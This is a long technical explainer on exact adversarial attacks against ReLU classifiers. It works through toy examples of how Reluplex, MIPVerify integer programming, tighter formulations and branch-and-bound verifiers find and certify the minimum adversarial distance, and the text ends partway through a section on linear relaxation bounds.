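# Provably Closest Adversarial Examples: How Exact Attacks Work and Why Their Reach Is Limited

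## What it means for an adversarial example to be provably closest

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, gives it a wrong label or a label the attacker chose. The input is usually an image. Adding a pattern too faint for a person to see can switch a neural network's answer to something unrelated, often with high confidence. Many fast methods can make such images, but they don't show whether a smaller change would also have worked. For a given input, a provably closest adversarial example is an altered version together with a proof that every valid input closer to the original keeps the original label. An exact attack is a procedure that produces both, up to a stated tolerance.

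Researchers wanted to find the closest adversarial example because defences that had survived the known attacks kept failing against new ones, and no later attack can beat a proven minimum distance. For example, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2020) circumvented all thirteen published defences they examined, although almost all had been tested against attacks tailored to them.

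### Classifiers, logits and labels

A classifier takes a list of numbers as input. For a greyscale image, each number is the brightness of one pixel, scaled to between 0 and 1. Images in MNIST, a standard test set of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels and ten possible labels. A neural network uses the pixel values to compute one score, called a logit, for each label, and predicts the label with the highest score. Many networks then convert the logits into probabilities, but the conversion keeps their order, so the logits alone determine the label.

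Between input and logits, the network alternates between taking weighted sums, which are linear, and applying a simple nonlinear function to each result. In the networks studied here, that function is nearly always the ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

Let f_j(x) be the logit of label j and c the label of the unaltered input x. The margin of c over j is f_c(x) − f_j(x). An untargeted attack succeeds when any margin falls below zero, since some other label then outscores c. A targeted attack must give one chosen label the highest logit. The nearest untargeted example is therefore the closest of the nearest targeted examples, of which an MNIST digit has nine, one for each other label. Bounds on distance combine the same way, and *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) computes one bound per target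 label and keeps the smallest.

### The minimisation problem

Nearly all of this literature uses Lp distances to measure how slight a change is. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any one input value, the L1 distance is the sum of the sizes of all the changes, and the L2 distance is the straight-line distance. If an attacker changes one pixel by 0.3 and another by 0.4, the L∞ distance is 0.4, the L2 distance is 0.5 and the L1 distance is 0.7. A small L∞ distance allows a tiny change to every pixel, while minimising L1 tends to concentrate the change in a few pixels.

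Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, state the problem in three lines:

minimise d(x, x′) over all x′
subject to: the label of x′ differs from the correct label of x,
and x′ is a valid input.

For images, "valid" means that every pixel stays between 0 and 1. The targeted version replaces the second line with the requirement that x′ receive a chosen label. The smallest achievable distance is called the minimum adversarial distance, d*. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, call an attack exact if it solves this problem to optimality and heuristic otherwise.

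If the new label must score strictly higher than every other label, there may be no closest adversarial example, only points that get closer and closer to the boundary between the two labels. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) avoids this problem by counting a tie as success, and the examples below do the same.

The distance d* is measured to the nearest change of label, whether or not that change is a mistake. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, trained some classifiers for which the required change was so large that the altered image really showed something else. The word "adversarial" fits only when d* is small.

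### The one case with a formula

Take a classifier with two labels and a single linear score w·x + b, where w is a list of weights and b a constant. A positive score means one label, a negative score the other. The closest point at which the score reaches zero lies at distance

d* = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The quantity ‖w‖_q is the dual norm of w. It is the L2 length of w for L2 distance, the sum of the absolute weights for L∞ distance, and the largest absolute weight for L1 distance.

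A change δ alters the score by w·δ, which by Hölder's inequality is at most ‖w‖_q times ‖δ‖_p in size. A change smaller than the formula's value therefore cannot bring the score to zero, but one of exactly that size can. Under L∞ the attacker moves every input value by the same amount, each in the direction that lowers the score. Under L1 the attacker changes only the input with the largest weight.

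Suppose there are two inputs and the score is 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2.1. At the starting point (0.5, 0.5), the score is 1.4.

| Distance | Dual norm of w | d* | Closest point with a different label (tie) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 3 + 4 = 7 | 0.20 | (0.30, 0.30) |
| L2 | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 0.28 | (0.332, 0.276) |
| L1 | 4 | 0.35 | (0.50, 0.15) |

Substituting any of the three points into the score gives zero. With more than two labels, the attacker repeats the calculation for every rival label, using the difference between its weights and the current label's, and takes the smallest distance.

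The formula can give the wrong distance when pixel values are bounded. At (1, 0.1), the same classifier has a score of 1.3, so the L∞ formula gives a distance of 1.3/7, about 0.186. The corresponding point has a second coordinate of −0.086, which is not a valid pixel value. Clipping that coordinate to zero, as the main attacks did when Hein and Andriushchenko wrote, gives (0.814, 0), where the score is still 0.34 and the label has not changed. The second input can fall by only 0.1, which lowers the score by 0.4, so the first input must fall by 0.3 to remove the remaining 0.9. The true minimum distance is therefore 0.3, more than one and a half times what the formula gives. The formula can also return a distance when no adversarial example exists, as it would if the constant were +0.5 instead of −2.1, because every valid input would then have a positive score.

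Hein and Andriushchenko showed that, in the linear case, an algorithm can still find the closest valid point, or prove that there is none, in about the time it takes to sort the input values.

### Why attacks bound the distance from above

A ReLU network is piecewise linear but has no such formula. Each ReLU is either on (its input is positive and passes through) or off (its output is zero). The activation pattern records which ReLUs are on. Within one pattern the whole network is a linear function, so the formula above applies. But the nearest decision boundary of the linear function around x may lie outside the region where that function describes the network.

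A network with one input and one ReLU is enough to show what goes wrong. Let the margin of the current label over its only rival be

m(x) = x − 0.1 − 6·max(0, x − 0.6),

with x between 0 and 1, and start at x = 0.5, where the margin is 0.4. Below 0.6 the ReLU is off and the margin rises gently with x. Above 0.6 the ReLU is on and the margin drops steeply.

Most heuristic attacks follow gradients. They repeatedly take a small step in the direction that most favours a wrong label, perhaps a thousand times, pulling the result back whenever it leaves the permitted region. At x = 0.5, the gradient points left, so the attack moves down the gentle slope and reaches a tie at x = 0.1, a distance of 0.4. The closest adversarial example is on the other side, at x = 0.7, only 0.2 away. The attack misses it because the first step to the right favours the correct label.

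The attack has only established that d* is at most 0.4. Any adversarial example gives an upper bound on d*, because the closest one cannot be farther away. A better search lowers the bound, but the result is still only an upper bound. Croce and Hein restart their attack from random points at half the best distance found so far. In the toy network these points are 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.7 happens to be the closest adversarial example, but the attack's output would not show that the search could stop.

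The same difficulty affects comparisons between attacks. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks and wanted to score each by how close it came to the optimum. Because they did not know the optimum, they used the smallest distance that any of the attacks had found for each input. This is a sensible measure for ranking attacks, but it is only an upper bound on the optimum, so it would not reveal a weakness common to all the attacks.

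### Why certificates bound it from below

A certificate is a proof that no adversarial example exists within a stated distance of a given input. If the certificate covers distance r, then d* is at least r. There may be no adversarial example just beyond r, since the proof method may be too weak to certify a larger distance.

Interval bound propagation takes the least computation of any way to get a certificate. It tracks only the lowest and highest value that each quantity in the network can take. Suppose the toy network's input can change by up to ε, where ε is somewhat larger than 0.1. Then x − 0.1 is at least 0.4 − ε, and the ReLU's output is at most ε − 0.1. Combining these two worst cases gives a margin of at least 1 − 7ε, which is positive as long as ε is below about 0.143. This is less than the true distance of 0.2 because the first worst case needs the smallest x and the second needs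 the largest, so they can't occur together.

Together, the fast attack and the fast certificate place d* between 0.143 and 0.4. Gaps of this size are normal on real networks. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) reports both kinds of bound for MNIST classifiers under L∞ distance. For both normally trained networks and networks trained on adversarial examples, the certified lower bounds were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the distances found by a gradient attack. The comparison covers only ten images because the tightest bound took so much computation. The gap alone also doesn't show how much is due to the attack overshooting d* and how much to the certificate undershooting it.

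An exact attack makes the two bounds meet. In the toy network, we can do this by treating the two activation patterns separately. With the ReLU off, the margin is x − 0.1 and reaches zero at x = 0.1, a distance of 0.4. With the ReLU on, the margin is 3.5 − 5x and reaches zero at x = 0.7, a distance of 0.2. There are no other patterns, so d* is the smaller distance, 0.2. The general method is to pick a distance between the lower and upper bounds and check whether an adversarial example exists within it. If one does, the upper bound falls; otherwise, the lower bound rises. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, repeated this search until the gap was below 0.001.

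### Verifiers and provable defences

The recipe requires a complete verifier, a program that, given enough time, always returns either a certificate or an adversarial example. It must account for the exact set of outputs that the permitted inputs can produce, and for a ReLU network this means dealing with activation patterns. Many ReLUs cause no difficulty. If the permitted change in the toy network is 0.05, the input to the ReLU runs from −0.15 to −0.05, so it stays off. If the permitted change is 0.2, the input runs from −0.3 to 0.1, so the ReLU is unstable and the solver must consider both on and off. With n unstable ReLUs there can be up to 2ⁿ patterns, which is why the worst case takes so much computation (the problem is NP-hard).

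Complete verifiers use branch and bound to avoid listing every pattern. This search splits the problem into cases and discards a case once a bound shows that it cannot contain a solution. In the toy network, a solver that has found the example at distance 0.2 can discard the "off" case as soon as a bound shows that the case contains no closer example.

An incomplete verifier is faster and may return "unknown". It replaces the exact set of outputs with a larger, simpler set, as interval bound propagation did above. If the larger set contains no wrong label, the certificate is valid. If it contains one, that output may be an artefact of the simplification. An incomplete verifier therefore never certifies an input that has an adversarial example within the stated distance, but it can fail to certify an input that has none. As Tjeng and colleagues note, a complete verifier with a time limit also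 leaves some inputs undecided, but unlike an incomplete verifier, it can resolve more of them with more time.

Incomplete verifiers can miss many robust inputs. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Adibi and colleagues, 2026) examines an MNIST network for which at most 48 percent of test inputs could be robust at the chosen distance. One verifier certified 14 percent of the inputs, and a second with tighter bounds certified 22 percent. Running the second only where the first had failed brought the total to 36 percent. In theory the tighter verifier should have certified every input the looser one did, but it often failed to converge. Together they left 12 percent of inputs with no verdict.

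Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and that have no adversarial example within a fixed distance. A complete verifier that finishes on every input gives the exact value. Without one, researchers can only bound it, with the certified share as the lower bound and the share still classified correctly under attack as the upper bound.

A provable defence is a way of training or running a classifier so that its predictions can be certified. During training, some provable defences compute an upper limit on the worst error that any permitted change to the input could cause, and adjust the network to reduce that limit. Training on adversarial examples instead reduces the error on the examples that an attack happened to find. That error is only a lower limit on the worst error, so it supports no certificate by itself. Randomised smoothing, which is applied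 when the classifier runs, classifies many copies of the input with random noise added and predicts the most common label. Its certificates hold with a chosen high probability instead of with certainty.

### A similar name for something else

Provably robust adversarial examples are different from provably closest ones. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues, 2020) uses the term for a connected region of inputs that are all provably adversarial. Its method, PARADE, draws a box around examples that an ordinary attack has found, then shrinks the box until an incomplete verifier can certify that the network mislabels everything inside. On one network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, such a region contained around 10⁵⁷³ adversarial images.

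PARADE is meant to produce attacks that still work after small disturbances, including the noise that randomised smoothing adds. It tries to find a large region of adversarial inputs and does not search for the shortest distance to the original image. It proves that a region somewhere near the original contains only adversarial inputs, whereas the proof for a closest adversarial example shows that no adversarial input is closer to the original than d*.

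## Finding the closest example with logic solvers and integer programming

The two exact methods described here date from 2017. Reluplex extends a logic solver, a program that decides whether a set of conditions can all hold at once. It returns only yes or no, so the attacker has to work out the minimum distance from a series of results. MIPVerify writes the whole minimisation problem as an integer program and gets the distance directly. Both use the fact that a ReLU network is linear within each activation pattern, and both try to avoid checking every pattern.

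### An example small enough to solve by hand

A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to follow both methods. The input x lies between −1 and 1, the attack starts at x = 0, and the margin of the current label over its only rival is

g = 1 − ReLU(x + 0.1) − 5·ReLU(−x − 0.2).

The two ReLUs take inputs p = x + 0.1 and q = −x − 0.2 and output P = max(0, p) and Q = max(0, q), so g = 1 − P − 5Q. The label changes when g ≤ 0.

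At x = 0 the margin is 0.9. Moving right lowers it and moving left raises it, so an attack that follows the gradient moves right and reaches a tie at x = 0.9. Checking all four activation patterns gives a different answer.

| ReLU with input p | ReLU with input q | Where the pattern holds | Margin there | Nearest x with g ≤ 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | −0.1 to 1 | 0.9 − x | 0.9 |
| off | off | −0.2 to −0.1 | 1 | none |
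| off | on | −1 to −0.2 | 2 + 5x | −0.4 |
| on | on | nowhere | – | none |

The closest adversarial example is x = −0.4, so d* is 0.4, less than half the distance to the example that the gradient attack found. Two ReLUs allow four on/off patterns, but the aircraft networks on which Reluplex was first tried have 300 ReLUs each, which allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns.

### Reluplex: violate the ReLUs, then repair them

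*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) builds on the simplex method, a standard way to find values that satisfy a set of linear equations and bounds. Simplex divides the variables into free ones, which the solver can set directly, and dependent ones, which the equations then determine. If a free variable is out of bounds, the solver moves it back. If a dependent variable is out of bounds, the solver swaps it with a free variable that has room to move in the right direction (a pivot), then sets it to an allowed value. If no free variable has room, no values can satisfy all the equations and bounds.

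A ReLU is not a linear equation, so simplex alone can't handle it. Katz and colleagues give each ReLU one variable for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allow the output to differ from max(0, input). Once every variable is within its bounds, the solver looks for a ReLU with such a mismatch and changes either variable to fix it. This may push another variable out of bounds, which the solver then corrects.

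Suppose the question is whether the example network has an adversarial example within distance 0.45. The conditions are that x lies between −0.45 and 0.45, that P and Q are at least 0, and that g is at most 0. With x, P and Q as the free variables, and leaving out some helper variables, a run can go like this:

| Step | x | p | P | q | Q | g | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | 1 | g is above 0; P should be 0.1 |
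| Swap g with Q, set g to 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | P should be 0.1; Q should be 0 |
| Swap q with x, set q to 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | nothing |

In the second row, the solver reaches the required margin by assigning an output of 0.2 to a ReLU whose input is negative, although the output should be 0. In the third row, it corrects this by changing the ReLU's input to match, which moves x to −0.4 and happens to correct the other ReLU too. The answer is therefore yes, and the solver found it without splitting either ReLU into cases.

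The solver can also get stuck in a loop. In the first step it could have swapped g with P instead of Q, which sets P to 1. Repairing that ReLU sets p to 1 and therefore x to 0.9, which is outside the allowed range. Pulling x back to 0.45 lowers p to 0.55, which violates the ReLU again, and the cycle can repeat. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each ReLU. When the count reaches five, a number that Katz and colleagues chose by experiment, it splits the problem into a case where the ReLU is off and a case where it is on.

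Splitting on p solves the example immediately. If p is at least 0, then x is at least −0.1, so q is negative and Q is 0. The margin can then reach zero only if P is at least 1, which requires x to be at least 0.9 and contradicts the bounds. If p is at most 0, then P is 0, so Q must be at least 0.2 and x must be −0.4 or less. The solver finds its adversarial example in this second case. Katz and colleagues prove that the procedure is sound (its answers are correct) and complete (some sequence of steps always leads to an answer), and that it always stops when repairs are limited in this way.

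Reluplex works out new bounds from old ones throughout its run, as in the two cases. Whenever the bounds force a ReLU's input to be positive or negative, the solver fixes that ReLU as on or off and never has to split on it. Bounds alone can also show that no adversarial example exists within a given distance. Within 0.225 of the start, P is at most 0.325 and Q at most 0.025, so the margin g is at least 0.55 and there is no adversarial example. Within 0.3375, the same calculation gives only g ≥ −0.125, which doesn't rule one out. Splitting on p raises the lower bound on g to 0.5625 in one case and 0.3125 in the other, so there is again no adversarial example.

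Tightening takes time, and other simplex programs use it sparingly, but Katz and colleagues often found that after they split on about 10 percent of the ReLUs, all the others became fixed. They also borrowed a technique from logic solvers for undoing bad guesses. If the solver is eight splits deep and finds a contradiction that follows from the fifth, it undoes the sixth, seventh and eighth together.

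#### What Reluplex could do in 2017

The test networks were 45 prototypes for an airborne collision-avoidance system, ACAS Xu, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. Katz and colleagues first tested six solvers on eight simple questions about two of these networks, with a limit of four hours per question. Of the general logic solvers, CVC4 and Z3 solved none, and Yices and MathSat solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial program for linear and integer programming, solved three in about a second each and timed out on the other five. According to its logs, only those five required case-splitting. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

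Harder questions took much longer. To prove one safety property for 41 of the networks, Reluplex needed about 1.5 million splits and 110 hours in total. The deepest chain of nested splits in each network averaged 47, so the solver left most of the 300 ReLUs in each network unsplit on any one path.

The implementation uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors can undermine its proofs. Exact arithmetic would avoid these errors, but it is usually at least ten times slower, and a large query can need millions of pivots. After every 5,000 pivots, the program measures the accumulated error and, if it exceeds 10⁻⁶, rebuilds its equations from the original ones. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this increases confidence in the answers but doesn't guarantee them.

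### From yes-or-no answers to a minimum distance

If there is an adversarial example within some distance, there is one within every larger distance. The answers therefore switch from no to yes once, at d*, and a search can find d* by narrowing the gap between a lower and an upper limit. Binary search starts with a lower limit of zero and always tests the midpoint.

For the example network, the gradient attack's result gives the first upper limit, 0.9.

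| Call | d* lies between | Distance tested | Adversarial example? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 0.9 | 0.45 | yes |
| 2 | 0 and 0.45 | 0.225 | no |
| 3 | 0.225 and 0.45 | 0.3375 | no |
| 4 | 0.3375 and 0.45 | 0.39375 | no |
| 5 | 0.39375 and 0.45 | 0.421875 | yes |

After five calls d* lies between 0.39375 and 0.421875. Ten calls bring the gap below 0.001, the tolerance that Carlini and colleagues used.

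The table uses only the solver's yes or no answers, but each yes comes with an example that may be closer than the distance tested. In the run traced above, the first call returned x = −0.4, so the upper limit could have dropped to 0.4 immediately. Binary search would still have needed nine more calls, all answered no, to raise the lower limit to within 0.001 of the upper one. Those nine calls would have proved that the example from the first call was the closest, to within 0.001.

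The search can start from any upper limit that is large enough. Carlini and colleagues took theirs from a strong heuristic attack, the Carlini–Wagner attack, because each call to Reluplex is slow and halving the starting distance saves one call. On their small MNIST network, trained in the ordinary way, the attack's examples lay 0.063 from the original on average under L∞ distance. About six halvings bring that below 0.001, whereas a search starting from 1, the whole range of a pixel, would need ten. Under L1 the average starting distance was 7.55, which takes about thirteen halvings.

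A close start also avoids the slowest queries. Katz and colleagues tested five inputs to one aircraft network at five L∞ distances. For one input, Reluplex proved that there was no adversarial example within any of the distances, taking 6 seconds at 0.01, 221 at 0.025, 1,331 at 0.05, 4,344 at 0.075 and 14,560 at 0.1. A larger region leaves more ReLUs unstable, so the solver has more cases to rule out. Finding an example can be much faster than proving that none exists. For another input, Reluplex found an adversarial example within 0.05 in 24 seconds but needed 609 seconds to prove that there was none within 0.025.

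If a solver call times out, the search has to stop before its lower and upper limits meet. Carlini and colleagues then recorded the smallest distance found so far, which is an upper bound on the true minimum, like the result of any heuristic attack. They reported the completed searches separately.

### Maximum and absolute value as ReLUs

The first version of Reluplex handled only ReLUs and L∞ distance. For L∞, the distance limit simply becomes a pair of bounds on each input value. L1 distance is a sum of absolute values, which are not linear. Carlini and colleagues got round this without changing the program's code, by writing other functions in terms of ReLUs:

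max(x, y) = ReLU(x − y) + y

|x| = max(x, −x) = ReLU(2x) − x

The first identity holds because ReLU(x − y) is the amount by which x exceeds y, or zero if it doesn't. For x = −0.4, the second gives 0 + 0.4 = 0.4. The formula for the maximum also lets Reluplex handle max-pooling, a common layer in image networks that outputs the largest of several values. Carlini and colleagues did not test this.

These extra ReLUs slow the search. L1 distance adds one for each of an MNIST image's 784 pixels, while the network itself has fewer than 100. On the ordinarily trained network, 6 of 90 searches finished under L1, compared with 38 of 90 under L∞. Fewer searches finished under L1 also because they started from larger distances, which required more solver calls.

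### The same problem as an integer program

An integer program is a problem of minimising a quantity under linear conditions, where some variables must be whole numbers. For a ReLU network, a variable restricted to 0 or 1 can represent whether a ReLU is off or on. Several groups came up with this approach at about the same time, and Tjeng and colleagues' tool MIPVerify made it much faster.

Let z be a ReLU's input, y its output and a the 0/1 variable. Suppose also that z is certain to lie between a negative number l and a positive number u. Four inequalities then describe the ReLU:

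y ≥ z
y ≥ 0
y ≤ u·a
y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

If a = 0, the second inequality requires y ≥ 0 and the third requires y ≤ 0, so y = 0. The first then requires z ≤ 0, and the fourth requires z ≥ l, which is already true. If a = 1, the first inequality requires y ≥ z and the fourth requires y ≤ z, so y = z. The second then requires z ≥ 0, and the third requires z ≤ u, which is already true. In both cases, y must equal the correct output.

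An integer program can minimise the distance directly, without a binary search. For L∞, Tjeng and colleagues add one variable ε that must be at least x′ᵢ − xᵢ and at least xᵢ − x′ᵢ for every input value i. Minimising ε makes it equal the largest change. For L1, they give every input value its own variable of this kind and minimise the sum. Neither distance needs extra 0/1 variables, so L1 doesn't add cases to the search as it does in Reluplex. L2 makes the objective quadratic, so the solver must support quadratic integer programs.

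An untargeted attack needs the largest of the other labels' logits to exceed the original label's. Tjeng and colleagues encode this maximum with inequalities and one 0/1 variable for each candidate label, so a single program can cover all the target labels. Before the main search starts, they remove many of these labels by dropping any whose logit has an upper bound no higher than another candidate's lower bound, since it can't change the maximum.

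For the example network, with x anywhere between −1 and 1, the bounds are −0.9 and 1.1 for p, and −1.2 and 0.8 for q. Let a and b be the two 0/1 variables. The program is to minimise ε subject to

ε ≥ x, ε ≥ −x, P + 5Q ≥ 1
P ≥ x + 0.1, P ≥ 0, P ≤ 1.1a, P ≤ x + 0.1 + 0.9(1 − a)
Q ≥ −x − 0.2, Q ≥ 0, Q ≤ 0.8b, Q ≤ −x − 0.2 + 1.2(1 − b).

The solver first lets a and b take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. This relaxation allows every true solution and some false ones, so its minimum is at most the true minimum. Here the relaxed minimum is 0, because the solver can leave x at 0 and set b to 0.225, which allows Q to be 0.18 even though the input of that ReLU is −0.2. With P at 0.1, the margin is then zero.

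The solver therefore fixes b. With b = 0, the relaxation gives a distance of 0.818. With b = 1, it gives 0.326, but a is still fractional. Fixing a = 0 as well gives 0.4, at x = −0.4, with every binary variable whole. Fixing a = 1 instead gives a contradiction. Nothing in the b = 0 branch can be closer than 0.818, so the solver discards that branch without splitting it further. It has solved five linear programs and proved that d* is 0.4.

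### Why the bounds l and u decide the speed

Any correct l and u give the same final answer, because the inequalities are exact once a is 0 or 1. While a is still fractional, however, loose bounds allow false solutions in the relaxation, so the solver has to branch more.

The example shows how much the bounds matter. If we already know of an adversarial example at distance 0.45, the solver only needs to search x between −0.45 and 0.45. The bounds become −0.35 and 0.55 for p, and −0.65 and 0.25 for q, and the first relaxation gives a distance of 0.129 instead of 0. With b = 1, the relaxation gives 0.393 instead of 0.326, close to the true 0.4, and b = 0 is impossible. Some earlier integer-programming verifiers used one number M for both sides, the larger of −l and u. In the example, this widens the bounds to ±0.55 for p and ±0.65 for q, and the first relaxation falls back to 0.

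Only an unstable ReLU needs a 0/1 variable. If u is 0 or less, the program can set y = 0, and if l is 0 or more, it can set y = z. Within distance 0.15 of x = 0, q is always negative, so only p needs a variable. Within 0.05, p is always positive, so the whole network is a single linear function.

MIPVerify therefore computes bounds for every ReLU before the main search. Interval arithmetic, the calculation behind interval bound propagation, is fast but gives loose bounds. For the example, it gives only g ≥ −0.125 within distance 0.3375. Linear programming accounts for P and Q depending on the same x, and gives g ≥ 0.3125, which proves without branching that there is no adversarial example within that distance. It is slower because the solver must run up to two linear programs for every quantity it bounds, one for the lower bound and one for the upper.

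Tjeng and colleagues noticed that once a ReLU's input u is known to be negative, a tighter bound on u is useless. Their progressive tightening method runs interval arithmetic first, then uses linear programs only for the ReLUs that are not yet certainly on or certainly off. They also compute all these bounds over the permitted region around the particular image, whereas earlier verifiers used the whole space of valid inputs.

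#### What each improvement is worth

Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect of each improvement by removing one at a time. The stripped-down versions stood in for four earlier integer-programming verifiers, which they couldn't compare with their program directly because none had public code. The task was to decide, for each MNIST test image, whether a network with 4,804 ReLUs had an adversarial example within an L∞ distance of 0.1.

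| Version | Finding bounds (mean s per image) | Main search (mean s) | Total (mean s) | Linear programs in the search (mean) | Images that timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full program | 3.44 | 0.08 | 3.52 | 1.9 | none |
| Linear programs from the start, no interval arithmetic | 7.66 | 0.11 | 7.77 | 1.9 | none |
| Bounds for all valid inputs, not just the permitted region | 1.49 | 56.47 | 57.96 | 650 | 0.47% |
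| One number M in place of l and u | 4,465 | 133 | 4,598 | 1,279 | 3% |

Progressive tightening saves about half the time and leaves the main search unchanged, as expected, since it loses no useful information. Restricting the region saves far more. Without it, the solver spends less time on bounds for each image because it can reuse one set (which took 3,593 seconds to compute and isn't in the table), but the looser bounds make the main search about 700 times slower. Using separate values for l and u matters most, reducing total time by a factor of more than 1,300.

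The network in this test was easy for the solver because it was trained with a provable defence, which tends to leave few unstable ReLUs. On average, 121 of its 4,804 ReLUs were unstable, and the solver finished without branching for more than 95 percent of the images. A network with the same architecture but trained on adversarial examples had 546 unstable ReLUs and took 136 seconds per image. The solver could also rule out fewer labels in advance for this second network, about three of the nine compared with between six and seven for the first. The total number of ReLUs is therefore a poor guide to how long a solver will take.

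For small MNIST networks under L∞, MIPVerify found d* 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. The comparison is rough because the Reluplex times came from another group's experiments. Part of the difference may also come from the underlying solvers, since MIPVerify runs on Gurobi and Reluplex uses a modified version of GLPK, a free solver. When Tjeng and colleagues ran MIPVerify on GLPK, the mean time in the test above rose from 3.52 to 35.78 seconds, and almost 4 percent of images timed out. This tenfold slowdown is too small to explain the whole gap.

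The same solver, Gurobi, had timed out on five of the eight questions in the Reluplex tests. Those tests used different networks and questions, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But together with the ablation, they suggest that an integer-programming solver's success on these problems depends heavily on how the problem is formulated.

### Tighter formulations

Tjeng and colleagues' four inequalities are the best possible for a ReLU as a function of one number. But the input to a ReLU in a network is a weighted sum of many numbers, each with its own bounds, and the inequalities are too loose for that case. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018) give a small example in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*. Let the ReLU's input be x₁ + x₂ − 1.5, with x₁ and x₂ both between 0 and 1, so that the input lies between −1.5 and 0.5. At the point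 (1, 0) the input is −0.5, so the true output is 0, but with the 0/1 variable at one half, the third and fourth inequalities both allow an output of 0.25.

The inequality y ≤ 0.5·x₂ rules this out. It is valid because the sum is at most 0 when x₂ is 0 and at most 0.5 when x₂ is 1, and the output never rises above the straight line between those two cases. The four inequalities can't express it because they involve only the sum, not the individual inputs. Anderson and colleagues show that the resulting error can be arbitrarily large, even with a fixed number of inputs.

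Their remedy keeps the single 0/1 variable and adds one inequality for every subset of the ReLU's inputs. This makes the formulation as tight as possible for one ReLU over a box of inputs. A ReLU with 784 inputs would need 2⁷⁸⁴ inequalities, too many to write down, so the solver adds them only as needed. It starts with the original four, solves the relaxation, finds the inequality that the solution violates most, adds it and solves again. Finding that inequality takes time proportional to the number of inputs. Anderson and colleagues report that a few rounds of this can speed up Gurobi by orders of magnitude on MNIST verification problems. The guarantee covers each ReLU separately, so the combined program for a whole network can still be loose. The method also doesn't help with the example network above, where each ReLU depends on a single input and the four inequalities are already ideal.

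An older formulation describes a single ReLU equally tightly by giving each ReLU its own copy of all its inputs. The number of variables then grows with the product of the sizes of neighbouring layers, which Anderson and colleagues found quickly becomes a burden. A tighter formulation can therefore be slower to solve.

*FormuEvo* (Yuan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to search for a good compromise. The models write candidate formulations as short programs, and Gurobi runs each one on practice problems. The models then use the solver's statistics to combine and alter the fastest candidates, and repeat the cycle for five generations. One test task was to find the minimum adversarial distance for small networks. The models developed their formulation on networks with layers of 20, 80 and 10 units, and Yuan and colleagues tested it on 100 problems using networks with layers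 of 40, 160 and 20 units.

The geometric mean time, which limits the influence of a few very slow problems, fell from 69.5 seconds with Tjeng and colleagues' formulation to 21.4 seconds. The number of problems solved within ten minutes rose from 71 to 86. A rival method, in which language models only add inequalities to an existing formulation, took 67.6 seconds and solved 73. The gain therefore seems to come from restructuring the problem. This fits the same experiments' results on the travelling salesman problem, where the formulation with the tightest known relaxation solved none of the 100 hardest cases.

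The method accepts a candidate formulation if the solver's results match the known optimal values on the practice problems. This catches most mistakes, but it doesn't prove that the new formulation always describes the same network as the old one. Without that proof, an exact attack can't guarantee that the distance it finds is minimal. Someone would have to supply the proof by hand, as Tjeng and colleagues did for their four inequalities. Even with the improved formulation, the solver ran out of time on 14 of the 100 problems, on networks with 40 inputs, compared with 784 for an MNIST digit.

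## Branch and bound with fast bounds

Gurobi solves the integer program for a ReLU network by branch and bound, solving a linear program for the whole network at every subproblem. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, give three reasons why this is slow. A general solver doesn't exploit the layered structure of the problem, it can't use the near misses that a gradient attack finds quickly, and it hardly uses graphics processors (GPUs).

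Later complete verifiers keep the case splits but replace the linear program with a bound that is looser and much faster to compute. A looser bound discards fewer cases, so the search must examine more, but a GPU can bound thousands at once. The idea of replacing one part of the algorithm while keeping the rest draws partly on *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019), which showed that earlier exact methods were special cases of a single family of branch-and-bound algorithms.

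The verifier in *Fast and Complete* (2020) keeps splitting on unstable ReLUs until every case has a positive lower bound on the margin or one case yields an adversarial example.

The example network from the integer-programming calculations has margin g = 1 − P − 5Q, where P = ReLU(p), Q = ReLU(q), p = x + 0.1 and q = −x − 0.2. Within 0.39 of the starting point x = 0, interval bounds give g ≥ 1 − 0.49 − 0.95 = −0.44, which is negative and so doesn't rule out an adversarial example. Splitting on the sign of p raises the bound to 0.51 where p is positive and to 0.05 where it is negative. Both bounds are positive, so there is no adversarial example within 0.39.

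### A line above and a line below

Interval bounds are usually too loose for networks with many ReLUs. The bounds in today's leading verifiers keep track of how each quantity depends on the input, by enclosing every unstable ReLU between two straight lines. If z is the ReLU's input and l and u are its bounds, as in the integer program, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

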